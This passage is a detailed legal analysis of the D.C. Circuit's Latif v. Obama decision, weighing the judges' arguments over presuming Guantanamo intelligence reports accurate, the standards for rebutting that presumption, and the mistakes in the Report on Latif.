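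Brown's division works well when one person accuses another. Suppose a report says that prisoner A saw prisoner B at a training camp. The judge presumes that A made the accusation but must still ask whether A was there, whether he recognized the right man and whether he had a reason to lie. Henderson wrote that the presumption "does not vouch for" such accusations. She cited *United States v. Smith* (1975), in which the D.C. Circuit presumed that a police officer had correctly reported a witness's description of a crime, but did not presume that the description was accurate.

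The presumption also leaves the judge to decide whether a statement was coerced. It may establish that a prisoner said he had trained with the Taliban, but he can still argue that he said it only to stop the interrogators from hurting him. Henderson agreed that the presumption does not resolve that claim.

The distinction between an accurate report and a true confession gives much less protection to a man who denies confessing at all. A prisoner knows whether he trained with the Taliban, and he normally has little reason to tell his captors that he did if it is false. A judge who accepts that he said it will probably believe it unless the prisoner can explain why he would have lied. Latif offered no such explanation, so in his case a presumption of accuracy had almost the same effect as a presumption of truth.

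Brown said that the presumption would probably never matter more than it did in Latif's case, and that it was not decisive even there. She noted that many prisoners challenged their treatment by interrogators or the quality of the sources, not the record-keeping. Wittes thought she was understating the change because the government relied so heavily on intelligence reports. Both can be right if the presumption decides only the few cases in which a prisoner denies making the statements.

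### How much it takes to rebut the presumption

The D.C. Circuit did not decide how strong a prisoner's rebuttal must be. In a footnote, Brown listed standards that courts had used elsewhere: "clear and specific evidence" in *Riggs*, "clear and convincing evidence" in a habeas case, "clear evidence" in a selective-prosecution case, and a less demanding test in at least some public-records cases. She chose none of them because she thought Latif would lose even if he had to show only that the Report was more likely than not inaccurate. Tatel complained that the majority "never says which" standard applies.

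The "clear and convincing" standard describes how sure a judge must be, and is stricter than a preponderance, while the "clear and specific" standard describes the evidence, which must bear directly on the fact in dispute. Evidence of one well-documented error might be specific without making a judge very confident that the whole report was wrong. The wording in *Riggs* varies between "clear and specific" and "clear or specific". Henderson used the second version and explained it as evidence "with real probative force", a requirement that would keep judges from rejecting a record over minor discrepancies.

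Brown's other remarks also leave the standard of proof unclear. She told the trial court that, without "other clear evidence", Latif's own account had to be credible, not just plausible. By "credible" she seems to have meant more likely true than false, which would be compatible with a preponderance standard. But her reference to "other clear evidence" would also be compatible with a stricter one.

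A more basic uncertainty is whether a presumption keeps any force after the other side has produced evidence against it. The D.C. Circuit addressed this in *Legille*. On 1 March 1973, a lawyer airmailed four patent applications from Connecticut to the Patent Office in Washington, which normally took two days. Three had to arrive by 6 March to keep the benefit of earlier filings in Luxembourg. The Patent Office stamped all four 8 March. The applicants relied on the presumption that properly addressed mail arrives on time, and the Patent Office relied on its procedures for dating some 100,000 items a month. The trial judge treated this as a contest between two presumptions and found the mail presumption stronger.

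The D.C. Circuit reversed and sent the case to trial. It held that a presumption controls the result only until the opponent produces enough evidence to support a finding in his favor. The presumption then disappears, and the judge weighs all the evidence in the ordinary way. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory. The facts behind the presumption remain evidence. In *Legille*, the judge could still consider the reliability of the mail and the care taken at the Patent Office in deciding when the applications had arrived.

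The court also quoted its own decision in *Stone v. Stone* (1943), which applied the theory to public officials. The presumption that an official did his duty "disappears so soon as substantial countervailing evidence is introduced", but a judge may still take into account that officials usually do their duty.

Under the main alternative, the opponent must also persuade the judge that the presumed fact is false. The Supreme Court originally proposed that approach for the Federal Rules of Evidence because the drafters thought the bursting bubble gave presumptions too "slight and evanescent" an effect. Congress instead adopted a rule for most civil cases that, as the D.C. Circuit explained, makes the opponent produce evidence but leaves the burden of persuasion on the party that had it at the start.

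Under the bursting-bubble theory, Latif would have needed only substantial evidence that the Report was wrong. He could point to his sworn declaration, his medical papers and the mistakes in the document. If that evidence was enough, the presumption would no longer have applied, and the trial judge would have weighed the Report much as Kennedy did. Brown instead made Latif responsible for persuading the judge. She wrote that Kennedy's order could stand only if Latif had rebutted the government's evidence with "more convincing evidence of his own".

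In the public text of her opinion, Brown did not explain why the presumption should survive contrary evidence. Henderson cited both *Legille* and *Stone* for the point that the usual reliability of officials has weight as evidence, but she did not mention their other point, that the presumption disappears once there is contrary evidence. One possible answer is in a footnote to *Legille*, where the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that some presumptions rest partly on strong public policies and have been said to survive contrary evidence. Brown based her presumption partly on judges' respect for the executive branch, which might qualify as such a policy, but she did not make that argument in the public text.

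### Who wins at different levels of doubt

A numerical example shows how the standards differ. Suppose, as in Latif's case, that detention is lawful if the report is accurate and unlawful otherwise. After hearing all the evidence, the judge estimates the chance that the report is inaccurate. Courts do not attach a fixed percentage to clear and convincing evidence, so the table uses 75% as an illustration.

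| Chance that the report is inaccurate | No presumption | Detainee must rebut by a preponderance | Detainee must rebut by clear and convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Government wins | Government wins | Government wins |
| 50% | Detainee wins | Government wins | Government wins |
| 60% | Detainee wins | Detainee wins | Government wins |
| 80% | Detainee wins | Detainee wins | Detainee wins |

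Requiring the detainee to rebut a presumption by a preponderance changes the outcome only when the evidence is exactly balanced. He then loses a tie that the government would otherwise lose. At a probability of 41% or 59%, the outcome is the same with or without the presumption. If the presumption instead disappears once the detainee produces enough contrary evidence, the government loses the tie as well.

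The clear-and-convincing standard has a much larger effect. Under it, the government wins every case in which the judge puts the chance that the report is wrong at anywhere from 50% up to 75%. At 60%, the judge would have to uphold a man's detention based on a report that the judge thought was probably wrong. That result is hard to reconcile with the rule that the government must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence.

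The table takes the judge's estimate of a report's accuracy as given, but the presumption can also change that estimate. This matters even when a preponderance of the evidence is enough to rebut the presumption. Judges rarely find evidence exactly balanced, so a presumption that weak would otherwise seem to make little practical difference. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 45% chance that a report is inaccurate, then raises the figure to 60% because nothing corroborates the report. Without a presumption, the detainee wins. Brown wrote that a presumptively reliable record needs no corroboration unless the detainee rebuts the presumption. If the judge must therefore ignore the lack of corroboration, the estimate stays at 45% and the detainee loses, even under the more lenient preponderance standard.

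The presumption can also matter when accuracy is only one of several disputed points. Suppose a report records another prisoner's accusation, and the judge thinks there is a 70% chance that the report is accurate and, if it is, a 60% chance that the accusation is true. The chance that the accusation is both correctly recorded and true is 42% (0.7 × 0.6), so the government loses if an inaccurate report proves nothing. The detainee cannot rebut the presumption by a preponderance, because the report is probably accurate. If the judge must then treat it as certainly accurate, the figure rises to 60% and the government wins, even though the presumption does not cover whether the accuser told the truth. If the presumption "only permits" the judge to accept the record, as Brown wrote in her other formulation, he can still doubt its accuracy and rule for the detainee.

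## Whether intelligence reports deserve the presumption

In the D.C. Circuit's *Latif* decision, Judges Brown and Tatel both accepted that courts presume officials do their duty, but they disagreed about why, and so about how far the presumption extends. Brown based it on comity, the respect that one branch or level of government owes another. On that view, judges can trust an office's records without understanding how the office works. Tatel thought that courts trust official records because the process that produces them is generally reliable, as when it is "transparent, accessible, and often familiar".

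The Report failed Tatel's test because officials had produced it in "the fog of war", by a secret method about which the judges knew almost nothing. He contrasted it with court dockets and tax receipts, which he called "mundane, quotidian data entry". Tatel required only that judges have some basis for thinking that a process usually gets things right. His words "for example" show that being open to view was just one such basis. Brown replied that courts often presume the accuracy of records from processes that are neither transparent nor familiar, but this only partly answers Tatel.

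### Respect between branches of government

When a state prisoner asks a federal judge for habeas corpus, a federal statute requires the judge to presume that the state court's factual findings are correct unless the prisoner rebuts them with clear and convincing evidence. Federal courts also generally presume that a final state conviction is valid when a later court uses it to lengthen another sentence. Brown reasoned that federal judges show state courts this respect because of federalism, and that the separation of powers calls for similar respect toward the executive branch's records. Since habeas law already had many such presumptions, she thought it would be strange to forbid one in the Guantanamo cases.

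Tatel thought the analogy to state-court findings made "little sense", because a state court makes its findings after a public, adversarial hearing before a neutral judge, usually with lawyers on both sides. The law professor Jonathan Hafetz made the same point in Balkinization (2011), calling an intelligence report "the antithesis" of such a finding. Tatel added that a state prisoner reaches federal court after other judges have heard his case, while habeas is the only process a Guantanamo prisoner gets. He cited the Supreme Court's observation in *Boumediene* that habeas judges historically seem to have had the largest role when there had been little or no earlier judicial review. This answer is convincing, because a federal judge who defers to a state court is relying on another judge who heard both sides, and no judge had heard Latif's case before Kennedy did.

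Brown also cited cases about ordinary records: a signed guilty plea, a court's minutes, a docket sheet, a probation officer's report and a report from a drug-treatment center. The last two came from hearings on revoking probation, where someone's liberty was at stake, as it is in habeas.

Tatel reread the probation cases and found that the judges had looked into reliability. In *United States v. Thomas* (1991), a probation officer testified about how the office prepared, kept and interpreted its reports, applied that knowledge to the disputed report, and faced cross-examination. The appeals court referred to a presumption of "reliability" and never used the word "regularity". In *United States v. Verbeke* (1988), the defendant could cross-examine the author of the treatment center's report, and no evidence discredited the report. A third court had allowed "demonstrably reliable" hearsay.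 As Tatel describes them, these decisions offer poor support for a presumption that applies before anyone has explained how a particular report was made.

| Record | What the judge could learn about how officials made it | Chance to question someone about it |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian tax receipt | The standard form and the route the payment took through the banks | None mentioned in the ruling |
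| State-court docket or minutes | Procedures that judges know from their own courts | The parties, usually with lawyers, took part in the proceedings |
| Probation report in *Thomas* | Testimony about the office's methods | Yes, a probation officer |
| Treatment report in *Verbeke* | Enough for the court to find it reliable | Yes, its author |
| The Report on Latif | Written government declarations, largely redacted in public | No, because neither side called a live witness |

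The tax receipts in *Riggs* are a better example for Brown. The D.C. Circuit presumed them correct without claiming any special knowledge of Brazil's tax offices. The court had been given reasons to doubt the receipts, though Tatel replied that courts have "no reason to question" such records. The Central Bank of Brazil was ordinarily immune from tax, and the judges acknowledged that foreign lenders who wanted American tax credits might have pressured the finance minister into ruling that the bank owed this one. The Tax Court had also found the receipts unreliable. The D.C. Circuit applied the presumption anyway, without first asking how accurate Brazilian receipts usually were. It cited older decisions about the acts and records of public officials, including foreign ones.

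*Riggs* still differs from *Latif* in several ways. The receipt was the only form that Brazil authorized for paying the tax and proving payment, and US regulations told taxpayers to supply a receipt if asked. The official who issued it did not have to understand what a stranger said in another language. A mistake in *Riggs* would cost the US Treasury money, whereas a mistake in *Latif* could keep a man in prison. *Riggs* shows that a court need not know an office well before trusting its paperwork, but it is weaker authority for trusting a kind of document whose accuracy judges had already found reason to doubt.

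The majority's side had two precedents closer than *Riggs* but relied on them less. The government's brief compared Latif's interview to an immigration interview and quoted *Espinoza v. INS*, a 1995 decision in which an appeals court said that a border agent "cannot be presumed" to be anything but an accurate recorder of a foreigner's statement. Henderson cited *Smith*, which concerned a police officer's report of a witness's story. Unlike *Riggs*, both cases are about recording someone else's words, but Tatel's public argument against the presumption discusses neither. He could have distinguished them under his own test, though not under Brown's, by answering that American judges regularly see police reports and border interviews and know how officers produce them.

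Comity explains part of the doctrine. In *Chemical Foundation*, the Supreme Court showed respect for Frank Polk's official decision by refusing to review his reasons. But respect for the executive branch does not help a judge determine whether an interpreter understood a prisoner.

Comity also cannot settle a conflict between two executive records. The two conflicting interrogation summaries in *Al Rabiah* both came from the executive branch and deserved equal respect, so a judge could choose between them only by asking which was more likely to be right. Emptywheel's blog post *Latif* criticized Brown for not extending the presumption to the intake form that recorded Latif's "medical papers", although she had said that detainees could benefit from it too. The fuller text of her opinion weakens this criticism, because she did not dispute that he carried the papers. She argued that a sick man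 could also have been a recruit.

An earlier D.C. Circuit decision also counts against basing the presumption on comity alone. In *Bismullah v. Gates* (2007), the court said it was "not at all clear" that the military tribunals reviewing detentions at Guantanamo were entitled to a presumption of regularity, because they lacked "the transparent features of the ordinary administrative process" and the officer who collected the evidence did not make the final decision. The tribunals were part of the executive branch, so if comity were enough, the court should have had no such doubt. *Bismullah* did not decide the question, and it concerned tribunals, not interrogation reports. But it shows that the court had treated transparency as relevant before Tatel emphasized it in Latif's case, and Brown did not respond to *Bismullah* in the public text of her opinion.

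### Expertise in wartime records

Brown also argued that judges have "no special expertise" in evaluating the executive branch's wartime records and should defer to people who do. She quoted a passage from *Boumediene* calling for "proper deference" to the political branches, and described wartime detention as the area where courts are least competent. But she thought the judges knew a good deal about how officials produced such reports, because the government had submitted declarations about the personnel, process and standards involved. She wrote that the court learned far more from these declarations than it knew about the foreign and state offices whose records it presumed reliable.

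Tatel was not persuaded that reading a description of the process made judges familiar with it. He accepted that the declarations had some value, but said that the judges had far too little experience of the process to make "comfortable" presumptions about the reports it produced. He also thought the majority was overlooking the expertise that the trial judges who refused to presume accuracy had gained from years of comparing government hearsay with other evidence.

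Brown's two points are in tension. If the declarations explained the process well enough to show it was reliable, a trial judge could read them and give the Report the weight it deserved. A presumption is more useful when the judge cannot assess the process, but then the declarations offer little reassurance. Brown might have replied that they gave a judge enough information to rule out suspicion, though not enough to second-guess the experts. That would be reasonable for technical matters, such as what an abbreviation means or how an agency labels its sources. But whether a translated summary accurately conveys what one man said is closer to the questions trial judges decide every day.

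The quotation from *Boumediene* also supports the presumption less than it appears to. It concerned "the procedural and substantive standards" for detaining people to prevent terrorism, not judges' deference to the government about the accuracy of a particular document. Tatel pointed out that the same decision required the habeas court "to assess" the sufficiency of the government's evidence, which he contrasted with presuming it.

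Experts within the executive branch may not have trusted such reports as much as Brown did. In *Al Odah*, the government had acknowledged the limits of unfinished intelligence, and Tatel wrote that reports like the one on Latif came with "cautionary disclaimers", although redactions hide their content. A judge who defers to the experts should presumably also heed their warnings.

Some former intelligence professionals later joined scholars of evidence and criminal procedure in arguing that the presumption did not suit early-stage intelligence, according to the Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Should Hear Latif v. Obama* (2012). They made this argument in a brief supporting Latif's request for Supreme Court review, so it was advocacy, but it shows that some people with relevant experience disagreed with the majority.

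### Incentives to get it right

In a footnote, Brown argued that the officials who interviewed Latif in December 2001 had "the strongest incentive to produce accurate reports" because they were looking for information that might prevent an imminent attack. In her view, they did not expect their work to end up in court and had no reason to frame innocent people as Taliban fighters, while Latif had every reason to lie once his freedom depended on his story.

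Tatel did not dispute that the officials meant well. He wrote that a judge could think reports made in those conditions were "prone to significant errors" without suspecting the officials of bad faith, incompetence or a lack of incentive. A well-meaning interpreter can still misunderstand an unfamiliar dialect. The officials' incentives are stronger evidence against deliberate falsification than against error, and Latif's main defense was that officials had made a mistake.

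The urgency that Brown emphasized could also have made mistakes more likely. Interrogators who fear an attack have reason to work quickly and pass on doubtful information, because missing a real threat may be much worse than pursuing a false one. A report can therefore serve its original purpose well and still be poor evidence in court. Suppose an interrogator hears an unclear answer and thinks there is a 20% chance it means that the prisoner trained with the Taliban. He may be right to report it so that others can check. A judge could not lawfully detain the man on a 20% chance, but if the summary leaves out the interrogator's doubt, the judge will see only a statement that he trained with the Taliban. Nothing public shows that this happened to Latif.

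The officials did not expect a court case, which gives reasons both to trust the Report and to doubt it. They had no motive to slant it to win in court, but they also had no reason to record their questions, name the interpreter or note how certain they were. Wittes (2011), in *Thoughts on Latif #4*, sided with Tatel partly for this reason. He wrote that errors in such documents "are not uncommon" and that nobody had designed them to be evidence in court. He saw little reason for a "blanket assumption" of accuracy, though he did not want judges to be especially skeptical of them either.

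### Room to innovate

The majority based its fourth justification on the Supreme Court's remark in *Boumediene* that the Constitution "does not resist innovation in the field of habeas corpus". The Court had allowed judges to make accommodations that reduced the burden on the military, as long as they did not impermissibly dilute the protections of habeas. Brown read this as an implicit invitation to develop rules case by case, and thought *Boumediene* gave judges a "modest" role beyond a few minimum safeguards. She accused Tatel of wanting courts to supervise the executive branch with skepticism, "if not" cynicism.

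Tatel replied that the D.C. Circuit's rule on hearsay was already a large accommodation, which judges balanced by weighing each piece of hearsay according to its reliability. Presuming the hearsay accurate as well would disturb that balance, especially since the prisoner would have to prove mistakes in a document he could barely read. Tatel also rejected the charge of cynicism, writing that courts have always been wary of hearsay without implying that the party offering it is dishonest.

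In a January 2012 JURIST commentary, Mark Denbeaux of Seton Hall University School of Law and his co-authors went further, calling the presumption "a covert attempt to circumvent the intent of *Boumediene*". That accusation about motive is hard to prove. Brown openly criticized *Boumediene* at the end of her opinion, complaining of its "airy suppositions", but a judge may dislike a precedent and still apply it honestly.

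According to Brookings, the military tribunals presumed that the government's evidence was both authentic and accurate. *Boumediene* rejected the tribunals as a substitute for habeas, so it would be odd for habeas courts to adopt one of their features. But *Boumediene* does not establish that a presumption of accuracy alone makes review inadequate, because the tribunals had other serious defects, including that prisoners had no lawyers, and habeas judges can consider new evidence and order release.

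Yin thought the majority's best argument was practical. The people who wrote an intelligence report may be dead or impossible to find. A prisoner can easily claim they misunderstood him, and the government may then have no way to answer in detail. Courts face a similar problem when someone says a letter never arrived. No mail carrier remembers delivering one envelope years ago, so courts assume he did his job unless there is evidence he did not. In *Al-Bihani*, the D.C. Circuit had worried that strict rules of evidence might force the government to go "into the battlefield" to prove its case.

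This argument supports a narrower rule than the one in *Latif*. Yin observed that when the government relies on its own translation of a captured diary, it can produce the original and let others check it, so there is no missing witness to replace. He thought a presumption might be defensible for interrogation reports but not for translations of documents, and he criticized the majority for not making that distinction. Even in an interrogation case, the government may have the interviewer's notes, as it said it did by the time of Latif's appeal.

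Judge Hogan's case management order had already dealt with this by requiring the government to show an undue burden first. Brown cited the order to show that presumptions were an accepted part of the Guantanamo cases. But she did not require that showing, so her rule applies even when a witness and the notes are available. Practical need is the most persuasive argument for the presumption, and a presumption that depended on need would have fit that argument better.

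Brown also argued that Latif's position would make the presumption "wholly illusory" at Guantanamo, because nobody could later fix the problems common to interrogation reports there. She was assuming that the presumption should apply. If poor translation and hurried notes are common in a whole class of documents, that could equally be a reason not to presume those documents accurate.

### What *Hamdi* allowed

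The majority's most important Supreme Court authority was *Hamdi*, in which four justices had approved a rebuttable presumption in the government's favor. The Northern Alliance had captured Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen, and handed him to US forces. To justify holding him, the government offered only an affidavit from a Defense Department official. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the four, said that once the government put forward credible evidence that a prisoner was an enemy combatant, the burden could shift to him to rebut it with more persuasive evidence, as long as he had a fair opportunity to do so. Brown thought this answered Tatel's objection that the presumption unfairly moved the burden of proof, because if the Constitution allowed such a presumption against an American citizen, it should also allow one against Latif.

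Tatel relied on the word "credible" in *Hamdi*. The justices had allowed the burden to shift after the government produced credible evidence, but they had not said that a presumption of accuracy could make the evidence credible. Kennedy had found the Report "not sufficiently reliable", so in Tatel's view the burden had never shifted to Latif.

Brown had a partial response to the charge of circularity. Before she turned to the presumption, she wrote that the Report had more than enough signs of reliability to meet a "minimum threshold of persuasiveness", which the D.C. Circuit had required in *Almerfedi* in June 2011. If that is what *Hamdi* meant by credible evidence, her reasoning was not circular, because the Report had passed the threshold before she presumed anything. In the public part of her opinion, however, she did not explain why Kennedy's doubts were compatible with that conclusion,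 even though it was his job to decide whether the evidence was credible.

Scardino (2014), in *Putting the Meaningful Back in Meaningful Review*, took a middle position. Scardino accepted that a presumption can have a place in detainee cases if judges use it carefully, but criticized the D.C. Circuit for applying it in Latif's case before the government had shown that the Report was credible. Scardino proposed a sliding scale, on which a trial judge would consider corroboration, redactions and the circumstances of capture before deciding whether a report deserved the presumption. This approach follows *Hamdi* more closely than either a general presumption or a complete refusal. But a judge who has considered all of those factors has already largely weighed the report, and may have little need for a presumption.

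Wittes agreed with Brown that the Supreme Court had contemplated and invited this kind of presumption in *Hamdi*, but noted that it had not required courts to adopt one. The majority could cite *Hamdi* to show that the presumption was constitutional, but it still needed a separate reason to think the presumption was wise.

### The D.C. Circuit's own cases

Brown and Tatel also disagreed about how to read their court's earlier decision in *Parhat*, which had rejected a military tribunal's evidence because nobody could assess it. Brown emphasized that the judges had not criticized the tribunal's presumption of accuracy, while Tatel emphasized their warning against "suggesting that whatever the government says must be treated as true". Neither reading settles much, because the presumption was already in the tribunal's rules and the court did not need to decide whether judges should create a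 similar one for constitutional habeas cases.

*Al-Bihani* gave Brown slightly more support. The prisoner complained on appeal that the trial judge had presumed the government's evidence accurate, and the D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by Brown, dismissed his procedural complaints as a group. In *Latif* she acknowledged that *Al-Bihani* "does not clearly hold" that the presumption is allowed, and said only that it was consistent with her new ruling. Tatel argued that the trial judge in *Al-Bihani* had reserved the power to presume accuracy but had not used it, and he cited a brief from a later case in which the government took the same view. As Scardino noted, Al-Bihani also did not contest the truth of most of the admissions used against him. His case therefore raised little doubt about whether interrogators had recorded them correctly.

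Tatel relied on four other appeals in which the D.C. Circuit had examined government documents without presuming them accurate.

| Case | Government's evidence | How the court tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Barhoumi* (2010) | Translated diary that listed him as a permanent member of a militia | Examined the diary's contents and other signs of reliability | Upheld the finding that it was reliable |
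| *Bensayah* (2010) | Redacted intelligence report calling him an al Qaeda facilitator | Looked for corroboration after the government dropped part of its case | Overturned the finding that it was reliable |
| *Al Alwi* (2011) | Summaries of his own statements to interrogators | Considered corroboration and other signs of reliability | Upheld the finding that they were reliable |
| *Khan* (2011) | Reports from informants | Compared them with photographs, items from his home and detailed declarations | Upheld the finding that they were reliable |

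Tatel argued that if a presumption of accuracy had existed all along, the judges in the earlier cases would not have needed pages of analysis, including the discussion of the diary's translation in *Barhoumi*, an opinion he had written himself. He thought the only thing new in Latif's case was that "here the government lost". Wittes found the contrast with the earlier cases persuasive and understood Tatel to be accusing the majority of working backward from the result it wanted.

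Brown answered that the government had not asked for the presumption in any of those appeals, so the court had no occasion to consider it. She was right as a matter of precedent, because a court does not reject an argument that nobody made by failing to mention it. Tatel replied that in *Barhoumi* the government had written that translations "are presumed to be accurate in the absence of evidence to the contrary". Brown said that the government had only been describing criminal cases in that part of its brief, and had itself called those cases "clearly distinguishable". Tatel conceded that none of the four decisions ruled out a presumption for certain kinds of evidence in some circumstances.

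*Al Alwi* is the most difficult of the four for Brown because the D.C. Circuit had stated a rule there that trial judges "must take the absence of corroboration into account" when assessing the reliability of a prisoner's out-of-court statements. Tatel said this directly conflicted with Brown's view that an unrebutted record needs no corroboration. Brown replied that the rule was "of no moment" in Latif's case because Latif was challenging only the accuracy of a presumptively reliable document. That answer works only if the document deserves the presumption, which was the point in dispute.

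*Al Alwi* and Brown's rule may be compatible if *Al Alwi* concerns whether a prisoner's admission was true, while Brown's rule concerns whether an official wrote it down correctly. But corroboration often bears on both questions. If another prisoner had independently placed Latif on the front line, his supposed confession would have been more likely to be true, and the Report more likely to be an accurate record of it. A judge who had to ignore the lack of such evidence when assessing the Report's accuracy would be ignoring useful information.

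The four cases also suggest that the government did not always need the presumption, since it won three of them on appeal without it. It won the last of these, *Khan*, because it had supplied more evidence. According to Scardino, the trial judge received statements from Army intelligence officers and unredacted versions of the reports. *Khan*, decided on appeal only five weeks before *Latif*, shows that the government could sometimes prove its reports reliable by presenting evidence, though not that it could have done so for every report from late 2001.

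Tatel and Brown also disagreed about what the government had requested in Latif's appeal. Tatel said the government had mentioned the general presumption only "in passing", to argue that Kennedy should have given it some weight, and had never urged a categorical rule that shifted the burden. Brown called the request "unambiguous" and quoted the brief's reference to a "strong 'presumption of regularity'". In the lines she quoted, the government asked judges to consider its expert declarations "in light of" the presumption. That request is compatible with treating the presumption as one consideration among several, which is weaker than what the majority gave the government.

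### Trusting officials without a presumption

Henderson defended the presumption by comparing it with the hearsay exception for certain public records in the Federal Rules of Evidence, although those rules do not decide what hearsay is admissible in Guantanamo cases. The drafters explained that courts assume an official will do his duty properly, and that records of regular activities are generally reliable. Henderson thought the presumption of regularity had much the same basis. She therefore counted the usual reliability of officials as evidence in its own right, and thought Kennedy had made a serious mistake by not applying the presumption.

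Henderson's comparison with the hearsay exception supports part of her conclusion, because a record deserves some credit when an official made it as part of his regular work. But the exception only lets a judge consider a record, and judges in Guantanamo cases could already consider all of them. A judge can admit a document and then disbelieve it. Henderson also quoted *Webster v. Estelle* (1974) for the view that public records deserve "great evidentiary weight", but the records in that case were an indictment and a court's docket sheet, neither of which depended on an unknown interpreter.

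Tatel criticized the majority but accepted parts of Henderson's argument. He agreed that officials usually do their duty and that this has value as evidence. He thought trial judges could give intelligence reports "a degree of support" by analogy to business records. Sworn declarations about how officials made a report could help show that it was authentic and, up to a point, reliable. He also agreed that a summary of a prisoner's own admissions is generally better evidence than an accusation from someone else, particularly an anonymous source. He wrote that judges might find many such reports reliable after examining them carefully.

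These concessions narrow the disagreement, since both sides would let a judge count the Report's official origin in its favor. Tatel would have the judge decide how much that origin counts, given the errors, the redactions and the lack of corroboration. The majority required the judge to start by accepting the Report and made Latif produce better evidence against it. Tatel's approach makes better use of the available information, because it lets a judge give a carefully documented interview more weight than a hurried one. Its main drawback is uncertainty for the government, which may lose a case because one trial judge finds a report less convincing than another would have.

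The academic criticism mostly favored Tatel. A student article by Al-Amyn Sumar in the *Harvard Law Review* concluded that the presumption was "at odds with both doctrine and policy", according to Wittes's *Al-Amyn Sumar on Latif and the Presumption of Regularity* (2012). Sumar worked from the first, heavily redacted version of the opinions and called the conclusions tentative. The doctrinal criticism is somewhat too strong, since *Riggs*, *Smith* and *Espinoza* gave the majority real support. The policy criticism is harder to answer. Even if a court may presume that an official recorded a statement correctly, it needs a good reason to presume this about documents in which trial judges had repeatedly found mistakes.

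## Whether the Report's errors were enough to rebut it

In the D.C. Circuit's decision, Judge Brown concluded that Judge Kennedy should have presumed the Report accurate and that Latif had not rebutted that presumption. Judge Tatel reviewed the same evidence and thought Kennedy had good reason to doubt the Report.

All three appeal judges accepted that the Report contained mistakes, though Brown and Henderson thought them minor. Much of the argument was about whether these mistakes made it believable that officials had wrongly described a patient as a Taliban soldier.

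### The mistakes in the document

According to the Report, Latif had left Yemen only once before, to accompany a friend "injured during the Yemeni civil war" to Jordan for treatment of "an injury to his hand". The hospital's letter shows that Latif was a patient there himself and had hurt his head. Latif read the Report as saying that the friend had the hand injury, which would make the Report wrong about both the patient and the injury. Kennedy singled out this mistake when he doubted the Report.

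Brown answered that "his" could refer to Latif. In that case only "hand" was wrong, and a note-taker could easily have misheard an interpreter who said "head". Either way, she thought the mistake was too small to matter, like the clerical errors in *Riggs*. Henderson added that the garbled sentence was partly true, because Latif had gone to Jordan for medical treatment.

Brown's explanation of "hand" is convincing, but it does not account for the friend. If "his" refers to the friend, the writer attributed Latif's injury to someone else. If it refers to Latif, the sentence still says that he accompanied an injured man, and not that he was badly hurt himself. A friend may well have gone with him, since Brown mentions that redactions hide such a person's name. But confusing two people's roles is more serious than writing one short word for another, and it is closer to the kind of mistake Latif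 alleged about his time near Kabul. Still, the interviewers probably cared less about an old hospital visit than about what Latif had done with the Taliban, and may have recorded the visit less carefully.

The Report also lists Latif as unmarried with no children, although he said in his 2009 declaration that he was married and had a son. Tatel counted this as an error, while Kennedy mentioned it only in setting out Latif's arguments. Brown was more persuasive than Tatel on this point. The official who filled out Latif's intake form in December 2001 recorded that he was divorced, and in June 2003 an interrogator wrote that he "would like to get married and have some children". Latif's only evidence of the marriage was his own word. emptywheel complained that the government's records conflicted and that Brown blamed Latif for the conflict. The records do differ over whether he had ever been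 married, but none of those Brown cited supports his later claim that he had a wife.

Latif also argued that someone had attributed another man's words to him. He told a military tribunal, "I am not the person this case is based on." That denial covered more than the Report, because the accusations before the tribunal included training at al-Farouq, an al Qaeda camp that the public text of the Report does not mention.

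The blog emptywheel suggested how such a mix-up might have happened. From other released documents, it inferred that the Report summarized interviews with at least nine prisoners, and that officials had questioned Latif on about 27 or 28 December, while Pakistan still held him. Someone working from notes on that many men could attribute one man's story to another. Redactions prevent outsiders from confirming the theory. Tatel's dissent discusses details that appear in more than one place, but too little of the passage is visible to show whether he meant other prisoners' interviews.

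In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, their request for Supreme Court review, three of Latif's lawyers, Remes, Livingston and Smith (2012), said the D.C. Circuit had also ignored evidence about translation. A Georgetown professor of Arabic had warned that nobody could presume the interpretation in these interrogations was fully accurate, even if the interpreter was a native speaker. The retired general who had organized intelligence work at Guantanamo called the military linguists "worthless". One linguist told a newspaper that she sometimes confused Arabic words, such as those for "communist" and "X-ray". The general and the linguist were describing Guantanamo, so their evidence shows that the military struggled to find good interpreters, but not that the one who interviewed Latif was bad.

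### What the medical evidence proved

Kennedy thought the medical letters of 1994 and 1999 supported Latif's story, but the two sides' medical experts disagreed. The government's expert, an army doctor, concluded that Latif was fit enough to fight. Latif's expert, Stephen Xenakis, replied that quick medical checks on new prisoners often miss problems. After studying Latif's records, he found evidence of a skull fracture and of lasting headaches, poor memory and concentration, and damage to his hearing and sight. He thought these would have disqualified Latif from serving in the US military.

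Kennedy did not think Latif's fitness to fight was important, but the expert evidence may also help explain the mistakes. A man with poor hearing and memory is more likely to misunderstand an interpreter and give different versions of his past.

Brown accepted that the letters supported Latif's claims about his health. She did not think they weakened the Report, because the government had to prove that he joined the Taliban, not disprove his injury. Ibrahim could have recruited him by promising him treatment. She pointed out that the al Qaeda facilitator Abu Khalud, whom the government believed to be Latif's Ibrahim, seemed to attract other recruits with practical benefits. One prisoner said Ibrahim had told him that he would find a bride in Afghanistan and that the Taliban would give him a house and an income. Another described a young man "with no future" who was tricked with promises of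 money and a wife.

Tatel objected that Kennedy had not found this to be true and that the government had never argued it. He argued instead that the medical history made it more likely that Latif needed treatment abroad in 2001, because he had needed it once before and a ministry had recommended it again two years before he left. Tatel wrote that the most plausible reason for a traveler to carry medical papers was that his trip had a medical purpose.

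Brown was right that the papers and the Report do not contradict each other. But evidence can make a claim less likely without contradicting it. Suppose eight in ten men traveling for treatment carried medical papers, compared with two in ten recruits, including those whom a recruiter had promised treatment. Finding papers on a man would then quadruple the odds that he was traveling for treatment rather than as a recruit. The papers would have no effect only if recruits were as likely as patients to carry them.

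Brown's theory also fits the Report less neatly than she suggested. In the public text of its "History" paragraph, Ibrahim persuades Latif by talking about jihad and Afghanistan, with no mention of medical treatment. If Ibrahim won him over by promising treatment, either Latif or his interviewers left out the main reason for his trip.

In *Latif's Death*, a September 2012 post, the blogger emptywheel objected that Brown's reasoning would let the government hold a sick man as a fighter because he had gone to find a doctor. This overstates her argument, since a man who went to Afghanistan for treatment and then joined the Taliban would still be part of it. But the promise of treatment explains only why Latif might have gone, and without the Report the government had no direct evidence that he then joined anyone.

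### Whether the presumption worked both ways

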